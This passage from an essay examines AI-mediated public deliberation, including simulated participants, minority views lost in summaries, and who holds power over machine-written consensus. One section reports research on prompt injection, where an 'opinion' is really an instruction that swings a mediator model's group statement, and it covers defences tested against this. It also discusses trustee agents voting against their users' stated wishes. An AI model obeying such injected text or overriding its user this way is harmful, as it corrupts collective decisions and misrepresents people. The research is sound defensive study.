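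Newer models have not solved it either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each model simulated 498 people, using their real age, sex, province, occupation and party.

Among the real participants who took a side, 57% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59% at the end. The simulated figure ranged from 29% to 89% at the start, depending on the model. After the discussion, all six models produced a majority for stopping, so a government relying on any of them would have got the wrong answer. When Jang and colleagues had agents write their contributions without seeing any others, the final results differed from those of the discussions by at most nine percentage points, which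 suggests that much of the change did not come from hearing other agents' arguments.

More detailed personas did not help in a separate test on Korean survey questions. GPT-6-sol's answers were 30 percentage points from the public's on average when it had only demographics, and 31 points away when it also had a life story. However, these stories were fictional, and the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Agents that reason step by step, or that are given long interviews like those Park and colleagues used, might do better.

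### Uses and checks

Organisers can already use AI agents to rehearse a procedure before people take part. A simulated discussion may show that the instructions are confusing, or the agents may raise an argument missing from the briefing. Jang and colleagues think agents are most promising for finding arguments, although they had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the agents'. Flechtner would also let AI summarise information, translate, and suggest points that participants have overlooked, since people would still weigh the arguments themselves.

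Predicted votes can help fill gaps in a large table of votes if organisers hold back some real votes to test the predictions. The predictions should be more accurate than guessing the average answer, both overall and within each opinion group. Where a prediction could change the result, asking the person would be safer.

Agents that speak for absent people in a real decision need stricter checks. All of Fell's participants initially preferred an agent that would act only with their explicit permission. In a consensus process, organisers could ask users to approve each opinion before it counts, and have the agent abstain when it knows nothing relevant about the user. They could also publish the result with and without the agents' opinions, and invite a random sample of users to take part themselves to see whether the outcome changes.

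These checks assume that a stand-in should say what its user would say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers agents that instead act in the person's best interests, even against their immediate preferences. In the town, such an agent might vote for a street closure that its user opposes because cleaner air would help the user's asthma. Comparing the vote with the user's own answers could not show whether the agent was right, and it would be wrong to count the vote as the user's agreement.

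Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that simulations should inform policy only if the people being simulated participate and someone is accountable for the results. They also warn against treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. A council that asked an agent to speak for disabled residents, for example, would still need to involve them in building and checking it.

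## Testing whether the agreement is real

People can answer for themselves, without an AI agent standing in for them, and still seem to agree when they don't. Suppose 90% of the town's residents endorse the rule "Only essential vehicles may use the main street at weekends". This consensus could be false in several ways:

- The text may be so vague that residents read it differently. A florist may count a delivery van as essential while the florist's neighbour does not.
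- The software that summarised residents' comments may have dropped a minority's view, so nobody could vote on it.
- Some residents may have approved the text to be polite, or because it was late and they wanted to go home.
- The agreement may be sincere but fade within weeks, or break down when an official first has to apply the rule.

### Measuring how vague a text is

Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and its wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorised. Under a later Canadian law, the House of Commons judges before a vote whether the proposed referendum question is clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, gives this example and proposes a way to measure such ambiguity.

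Raters read a policy and a particular case, then say whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and then no counts as 1, and one who answers no and then yes counts as 0. A rater who thinks the policy does neither counts as 0.5. If p is the average over all raters, the case scores

4p(1 − p)

The chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, so doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. Here is how ten residents might apply the town's rule.

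| Case | Residents who say the rule permits it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance | 10 | 0 |
| A van delivering to the chemist | 9 | 0.36 |
| A wedding car | 5 | 1 |

The rule's ambiguity is 0.45. Replacing "essential vehicles" with "ambulances, fire engines and police cars" would probably bring all three scores close to zero, though it might lose the votes of residents who had assumed the original wording included the chemist's van.

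A case can score highly because raters confidently disagree or because they are all unsure. The score also depends on which cases and raters the organisers choose, so texts can only be compared by score if the same kinds of people have applied them to the same cases.

Recruiting people to judge hundreds of statements is expensive, so the researchers also built an automated version. GPT-5 writes difficult cases and invents stakeholders with opposing outlooks, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the cases from each stakeholder's point of view. To compare this with human judgment, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies and collected 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. One policy was "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and one case was a professor who had publicly endorsed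 Holocaust denial. Readers might disagree about whether the policy forbids this or has no bearing on what a professor may say.

The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. In another test, half the policies sounded vague but were clear in practice, and half sounded clear but were vague in practice. The direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed that test to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The result is still a good reason to try a text on cases instead of judging it by how precise it sounds.

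### Whether vagueness wins support

Negotiators sometimes choose vague wording to postpone a disagreement. If this worked with the public, vaguer statements should win more support from both sides. Dong and colleagues tested this in four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They used 413 statements that at least a fifth of each opinion group had responded to, and scored each by its approval rate in the less favourable group. Vaguer statements did not score higher in any of the four conversations. In the one about energy, they seemed to score slightly lower.

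The researchers also examined statements that the Habermas Machine had written for its representative assembly, using only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the position. As statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed with them, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness won over few opponents.

These results count against the idea that vagueness makes statements popular, but they are not conclusive. The data are correlational, and vague statements may differ from clear ones in other ways, such as length. Simulated raters produced all the ambiguity scores for the Polis and Habermas Machine statements, and nobody has checked those scores against human judgments. Errors in the scores could hide a real link between vagueness and popularity. The 0.48 correlation comes from only one subject, campus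 speech. Even if vagueness doesn't help on average, a particular popular statement may still be vague, so the town would have to test its own rule.

### Minority views lost in summaries

In a large consultation, a view can be left out of the summary before anyone votes on it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise public opinion on ten questions, such as how to change tipping and whether to accept more refugees. For each question, 300 Americans wrote their opinions, and five models summarised samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well a summary reflected it, among other things.

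The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small judge model, which estimates from 0 to 1 how well a summary represents a given opinion. The judge then scored summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. To find minority opinions, the researchers used software to pick out those whose meaning was unusual among people with the same stance or theme. On average, the summaries scored 0.036 lower on representing these opinions than on representing the rest. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001. The gap for minority opinions was similar for all 18 models.

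A random selection should have a gap close to zero, so almost any real difference would be many times larger, which makes that ratio less alarming than it sounds. On the five-point scale that people used, 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, although the next best model's correlation was just 0.20. And a summary need not include every unusual opinion, such as one the software picked out from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

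For each of two questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 new people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Among those who said yes, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (more than half a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The two methods mostly identified different people as minorities, but both groups did worse than everyone else.

A small average loss can also hide a large one for particular groups. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, which drew responses from more than 11,000 people. The government used language models, with human reviewers, to process the responses. For two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, Mahajan measured how close in meaning every response was to the nearest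 summary sentence. Average closeness was 8% to 9% lower than when six randomly chosen responses replaced the summary. Part of this gap may be due to style, since participants probably write more like each other than like a government document.

Mahajan counts about 16% of participants as effectively excluded. That total means little, because the cut-off is one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that point. The differences between groups are more informative. The share below the cut-off was 88% among people who distrusted technology and its oversight, 79% among those who criticised the way schools use technology, and zero among those who wrote about building public trust in AI. Some sceptics were well represented, however, since fewer than 1% of a group that doubted the value of AI in education fell below the cut-off.

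Summaries can preserve minority views. Tessler and colleagues found that these views had at least proportional weight in the Habermas Machine's statements. But its groups were small, and every member could object to the draft, which people who respond to a government consultation can rarely do.

### Silence and politeness

Organisers can also mistake silence for agreement. In the 100 online groups in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, about a fifth of the participants never posted. They may have agreed, been bored or not wanted to argue, and the records cannot show which. Even among the 45 groups where everyone posted, only 51% reached full consensus.

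There seems to be little direct evidence on how often people endorse a machine-written statement out of politeness or fatigue. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure, but people who endorse a statement out of politeness might also avoid reporting pressure. Organisers could test for politeness by randomly assigning people to answer in private or in front of the group, and for fatigue by varying whether a question comes early or late in the session.

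### How long agreement lasts

The best evidence on whether agreement lasts comes from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues combined participants' answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked the same questions again ten months later.

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
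|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

After ten months, most of the change in participants' opinions had disappeared, and the remaining effects seemed to vanish when the researchers compared participants with the control group. That period included the start of the pandemic and much of a bitter presidential campaign, so the changes might last longer in calmer times.

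Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is reasonable if the result is advice to a government, but less reassuring if the participants themselves have to keep an agreement, as the town's residents would.

A later event had more lasting effects. In June 2023, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, a national sample of voters met online to discuss democratic reform. The Lab surveyed them again about three months later. Support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions after their release rose from 50% to 65% during the event and was still 58% in the later survey. On some questions, the parties also remained closer than they had been before the event. Beforehand, 73% of Republicans and 43%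 of Democrats wanted every state to audit a random sample of ballots. Three months afterwards the figures were 77% and 55%, so the gap had narrowed from 30 points to 22. However, the Lab's summary reports only policy changes that were still statistically significant, so it probably makes the changes in opinion look more lasting than they were.

Short exchanges of text may have weaker lasting effects. In two experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade people moved their attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of that change remained. Persuading someone is different from helping a group to agree, but the Habermas Machine also relies on short written exchanges, and its experiments measured changes of opinion only at the end of the session.

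### A sequence of checks

An organiser could run the following checks on a consensus statement. Some are supported by much stronger evidence than others, and no study seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Apply the text to hard cases. Before the final vote, members of each opinion group judge whether the text permits a set of realistic cases, including some that are likely to divide them. If they split, someone should redraft the text or record the point as unsettled. Dong and colleagues have not yet shown that their ambiguity score predicts later disputes. They do cite research by Hall and Paschal, who had a language model score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out according to what happens in the world. The scores could partly predict which contracts people would later dispute. Simulated raters can help to find difficult cases, but real members should judge them.

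2. Ask a fresh sample. People who helped write a statement may support it because they worked on it. Fish and colleagues showed that this check is practical when they tried their abortion statements on new people, most of whom felt well represented. That was a test of a slate, and a single text would probably have done worse. High approval also doesn't mean a text is good. In *Agora* (2026), students revised policy statements while software predicted how much support they would get. Students who used the full version of the tool wrote better statements than a control group, but both groups ended with about 70% to 75% predicted support.

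3. Have each group's members confirm that the text speaks for them. The organisers should count the answers separately for each group, and ask what is missing as well as whether people agree. Konya and colleagues did the counting in the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' final vote, which shows that the check can work in very difficult circumstances. Evidence that it makes an agreement last longer is lacking.

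4. Trace each sentence to people's contributions, and trace the contributions back to the text. In the Canadian summaries, Mahajan could match 77% and 83% of the key phrases to something participants had written. But only 13% and 18% of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan considers this pattern inconsistent with good-faith summarising, which seems too strong, since six sentences cannot hold thousands of ideas. Still, checking only that each sentence had a source would have missed the loss. Tracing can also reveal changes of meaning. One summary reported that people wanted critical thinking emphasised over narrow technical training, while the closest responses wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI.

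5. Ask again weeks later. The same people should answer the same question, preferably alongside a control group, and judge a few new cases. The American follow-ups are a good reason to do this, but they tracked opinions on policies. Comparable evidence on whether people still endorse an AI-written consensus statement weeks later seems to be lacking.

6. Publish the disagreements. Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that AI summaries of public input should preserve disagreement, and that the people they represent should be able to contest them. This is an argument about what governments owe the public, and evidence on whether publishing disagreements makes an agreement more durable is lacking. It would at least make a false consensus harder to announce. The town's notice could report that 20 of the 30 people in group B accept a six-month weekend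 trial, that 18 of them reject a permanent weekend closure, and that the residents who tested the rule on essential vehicles were evenly split over wedding cars.

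## Who has power when an automated system states the agreement

Even an accurate notice about the main street gives power to the people behind it. They decided to ask about closing the street, chose what the software should look for, and will decide whether the council has to act on the answer, while most residents see only the notice.

### From the question to the announcement

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it could change in the town |
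|---|---|---|
| The question | The council or agency that pays for the exercise | "On which days should the street close?" leaves out keeping it open |
| The invitation | The organisers, often with a survey company | An open invitation could miss delivery drivers and people from nearby villages |
| The groups | The software's developers, through its default settings | Splitting group A in two puts permanent weekend closure ahead of the six-month trial |
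| The objective | The developers, or organisers who change the settings | The highest total favours permanent closure, while the lowest group rate favours the trial |
| The model and its training | An AI company | The drafts might dwell on air quality and barely mention deliveries |
| The stopping point | The developers or organisers | Stopping before residents can criticise a draft would probably give the minority less weight |
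| The use of the result | The council | It can treat the text as advice, as a mandate, or as cover for a decision it has already made |

One team at DeepMind made nearly all of these choices in the Habermas Machine experiments. According to Palomo Hernández, the researchers wrote some example questions, a language model produced more like them, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments, without defining those terms. One question was whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which can imply that those taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández contrasts this process with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda, but accepts that another organiser could let participants choose the questions.

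Researchers normally control everything in an experiment. A council that used the same system would have to decide who makes each choice, including when to stop. Tessler and colleagues describe a process that repeats until a point fixed in advance, and in their 2024 study that point came after one round of critiques. An organiser who could stop the process at any time would have more power, because they could wait for a draft that suited them.

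### The critics

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but sees problems with the kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, how morally inclusive it is, and the idea of rationality it assumes. Volpe considers these problems practical because they affect people's autonomy. The town example suggests one way to understand this, since a shopkeeper who accepts a weekend closure because software found wording they didn't mind may have no reason of their own to give for the decision, while one who accepts it because a neighbour answered their objection can explain it.

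Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. They wrote that they named it after him because he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose a position, but a discussion does not fail if they never reach it. In 2022 Habermas even called consensus "unattainable". He also requires that people can always challenge anything, including the procedure and the outcome. The machine's participants write and rank in private, and cannot change the question or the rules.

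Palomo Hernández argues that the design contains a theory of democracy in which speed, scale and endorsement are valuable, and preferences are something to predict and satisfy. In Palomo Hernández's view, deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. Because participants never argue with one another, Palomo Hernández attributes their changes of opinion to the machine's predictions of what they would accept. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the drafts contained other members' reasons, and some participants may have found those reasons convincing.

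*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a wider criticism from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that looking for technical solutions to democracy's problems depoliticises them and sidelines the organisations between citizens and government. A traders' association in the town, for example, can call meetings, publish its own plan and campaign against a councillor. If the council consults residents one at a time through software, it may learn what every trader thinks, but the traders lose the strength they had as a group. Making the mediator faster or more accurate would not restore that strength.

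Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to the lack of contact between people. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on BLOG@CACM, Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods, making policy by interacting only with the machine. Sætra would not call this deliberation, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other. Sætra also warns that people who think of a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

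### The defence, and a dispute about losing

Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Private mediation frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear, but it may not build trust, empathy or the habit of returning favours. They leave open whether people need these to write a good proposal, or to accept it and carry it out later. They also point out that a discussion in a room disadvantages everyone outside it. For example, thousands of residents may have no say in a discussion that helps twelve of them respect one another.

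Proponents mainly argue that a new method could be imperfect and still improve on what governments do now. Focus groups are small, door-to-door canvassing is expensive, and poll results depend on how the questions are worded. Citizens' assemblies take so much time that people with more time, knowledge or organisation can dominate them.

Tessler and colleagues also argue that the Habermas Machine is more open than a chatbot asked for a compromise, because it chooses among drafts with an explicit voting rule. Anyone can examine the rule, and organisers can replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. The researchers would add continuous monitoring, for example by measuring how much each side's opinions influence the statements.

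Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that people on the losing side would have enough reason to accept a result written by a language model. After a show of hands, the losers can count the hands. A more complicated voting formula is harder to follow, but anyone can rerun it. A language model may write something different each time, nobody can trace exactly how it got from the participants' opinions to the text, and nobody can guarantee that an outsider did not interfere.

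These two arguments are mostly about different steps. In the 2024 procedure, participants ranked the last few drafts themselves, and anyone with their ballots could repeat the count. Before that, the machine had used predicted rankings to discard 60 other drafts, and a resident would never know if the compromise they would have liked most was among them. Publishing all the drafts and predictions would answer part of the objection, but it would not show which compromises the model did not write.

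Lazar and Manuali also question whether politics lacks proposals. Open debate usually produces plenty, and whether a compromise succeeds depends on interests and strategy, which the experiments leave out. They suspect that with more at stake, people would quickly sort machine-written statements by political side.

They still see uses for language models. Accurate summaries could make it easier to take part in a consultation and to hold officials to account. They conclude that the models should stay out of formal decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and put pressure on their leaders. Tessler and colleagues also consider informal online debate a clear application, and they want the machine's statements to be proposals rather than decisions.

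They disagree more about the cases in between. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that parties could use a mediator to negotiate the wording of a law or an international agreement, if they all consented. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They compare the results of these systems to a compass, which helps a group find its way without fixing the route, and warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact. Even a text that is officially advice can become hard to resist once a council announces that "residents have agreed".

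### When a model serves some people better than others

Human mediators can be biased too, but Lazar and Manuali point out that the biases of many people are likely to partly cancel out, and that others can hold each person responsible for mistakes. A model used by a thousand councils can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

Bias can enter through the drafts, for instance if the model makes one side's reasons sound more sensible. It can also enter through the predicted votes, even when the voting rule is public and fair. Suppose 48 of 100 residents write standard English and prefer draft X, while the other 52 write in a dialect and prefer draft Y. The table shows the average result with two reward models, each about 85% accurate overall.

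| Accuracy for the 48 | Accuracy for the 52 | Predicted votes for X | Predicted votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 48.6 | **51.4** |
| 95% | 75% | **58.6** | 41.4 |

Y still wins when accuracy is equal, because the errors nearly cancel, but when accuracy is unequal X wins comfortably, although most residents prefer Y. An audit that checked only the vote count or the overall accuracy would find nothing wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest accounting for the uncertainty of each prediction and using voting methods that are robust to a few errors, but they acknowledge that such methods do not fully correct a biased reward model.

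There seems to be little direct evidence on bias in mediation. DeepMind checked for a crude political slant and found none, but prompted models served simulated conservative voters badly. In the charity study, facilitators with no stated preference still changed where some of the money went.

### Participants who give the model instructions

Participants can also try to capture the process. An organised group can flood an open invitation with its own members or exaggerate its views, as it could in an ordinary consultation. If the system uses a language model, someone can also attempt prompt injection, which means submitting an "opinion" that is really an instruction to the model. This is possible because the model receives both the organiser's instructions and the participants' opinions as text.

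Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions that people in the UK had written for the Habermas Machine. For each of 62 policy questions, the study replaced one person's opinion with an instruction, and seven small language models wrote group statements with and without the instruction. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis covered only cases where the original statement matched the majority's view.

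When the inserted text pushed for agreement, 79% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the unfavourable ones became favourable. When it pushed against agreement, 49% of the ambiguous statements and 35% of the favourable ones became unfavourable. Ambiguous statements were easier to change in all seven models. Evenly divided groups, which may have the most use for a mediator, are therefore also the most vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

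Some of these statements might have changed anyway, because each group had only three to six opinions and the inserted text replaced a real one. The test also used small models and left out the mock election and the critiques. An election may not help much if the instruction has slanted every draft, but participants who read the result could still object to it.

In nearly all the models, inserted texts succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. This weakness may therefore help one side more, even though anyone can exploit it.

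Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one after another to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. A statement counts as wrong here if its stance no longer matches the one expected from the majority.

| Defences | Wrong statements |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detect and delete inserted instructions | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the model to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

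The detector found 99.3% of the inserted texts and did not flag any real opinions. Most of the errors that remained after deletion therefore can't have come from the inserted texts. They probably arose because the small model was bad at adding up opinions, which would explain why training it to count helped most. Other kinds of training against inserted instructions left 46% to 47% of statements wrong, and giving an untrained model a calculator left 29.6% wrong. Even when nobody had interfered, the full set of defences changed the stance of about 15% of statements.

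These defences train the model to follow the majority, though the town might want to leave open whether the majority should prevail. A council that wants a text both opinion groups accept would have to define a wrong statement differently, and might not get the same protection.

### When developers consult the public about their own AI

The conflict of interest is especially serious when an AI developer runs the process and the agreed text will govern its own system. In Collective Constitutional AI, the same researchers filtered the public's statements and tested the finished model. OpenAI chose which public objections to its rules to act on.

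A developer that consults people about its assistant's rules can influence the result without acting in bad faith. It is more likely to ask how the assistant should behave than whether to release it at all. A rule against a profitable use could cost it far more than a rule about politeness. Outsiders may be unable to check the developer's claims about what training cannot achieve. If its own model drafts the agreement, any slant in that model could pass into the rules, then into the next model and the next consultation.

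Palomo Hernández suggests that Google can benefit from the Habermas Machine even if nobody uses it, because research showing AI reducing political conflict makes the technology more appealing, and people who see less risk in AI may demand less regulation. The argument concerns incentives, and Palomo Hernández does not measure any effect on public opinion. Lazar and Manuali mention that some critics dismiss such company-funded projects as "democracy-washing", but prefer to judge the projects on their merits. Tessler and colleagues, who all list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, leave open who should train and run such a system.

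One reason to involve the developer is that nobody else can change its model. An independent assembly might write excellent rules that no company adopts. One solution is for an outside body to choose the question, the participants and the mediator, while the developer says beforehand how it will respond to the result and later explains each rule it rejects. Outside testers could then check whether the trained model follows the rules the developer accepts. The developer would still decide whether to use the result, unless a law or contract removed that choice.

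How much of this is worth doing depends on what the rule governs. Lazar and Manuali argue that equality and public control matter much more for the state's coercive power than for how a chatbot talks to people. A rule about medical advice or political persuasion seems to fall between the two.

### Safeguards

Organisers can start by publishing the objective, the code and the instructions to the model, ideally before anyone votes, so that nobody can pick a formula after seeing which text it favours. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives sign a document in advance that limits how much weight the software gives to endorsement, coverage of different views and minority concerns. DeepMind published the questions and data from its experiments, which made the tests of inserted instructions possible, although Palomo Hernández noted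 in 2025 that the machine itself was not available to the public. Openness also helps attackers, because, as Gudiño-Rosero warns, they can study any published detector and learn to get around it.

Using more than one model makes it harder for a single company's choices to decide the text. Suppose two models each leave a particular minority view out of 10% of their drafts. If their mistakes are independent, both will leave it out only 1% of the time. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the figure could then be close to 10%. The seven models in the injection study came from different organisations but shared a weakness. Someone also has to decide what happens when the models disagree.

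A right to contest the text would let participants object to how it represents them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* offers a blueprint, still to be tested, in which each person could challenge three clauses per round, and people from underrepresented groups up to five. Software would show which contributions probably led to a clause, and would test this by writing the clause again without them. The scheme's weakness is that people can only challenge what they notice, and few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents. Whoever rules on the challenges also gains power, so that should not be the person who approved the draft.

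The same scheme would require every draft to name the remaining conflicts of values. A model might describe an objection more mildly than the people who hold it would, so it seems better to let dissenters write their own minority report. They would first need to find one another, which is difficult if everyone takes part alone and in private. The organisers could offer to put people who rejected the text in touch with one another.

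Human ratification, where a text has no force until people approve it, prevents the worst outcomes but leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the proposal. Suppose a street is open every day and a resident wants it closed two days a week. If the only choice is yes or no, the resident should accept any plan that closes it for fewer than four days, because that is closer to two than zero is. Lazar and Manuali similarly point out that people may approve of the slate of statements by Fish and colleagues even though there is another slate they would like better. Allowing amendments, or a vote between several texts, would reduce the drafter's power.

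An independent operator could run the process in place of the council or the AI company. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) calls for AI platforms that serve the public interest and for independent audits of algorithms, although the article is about referendums started by citizens. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens control the models that represent them, and sees projects such as Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities, as a step in that direction. But public control does not make a model secure, and Apertus was one of the seven models that could be swayed by inserted instructions. An operator also depends on whoever pays it. If the council can replace an operator whose results it dislikes, the operator may learn to produce results the council likes. The traders and the residents who want the street closed could appoint the operator jointly, but then either side could delay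 the process by refusing to agree on one.
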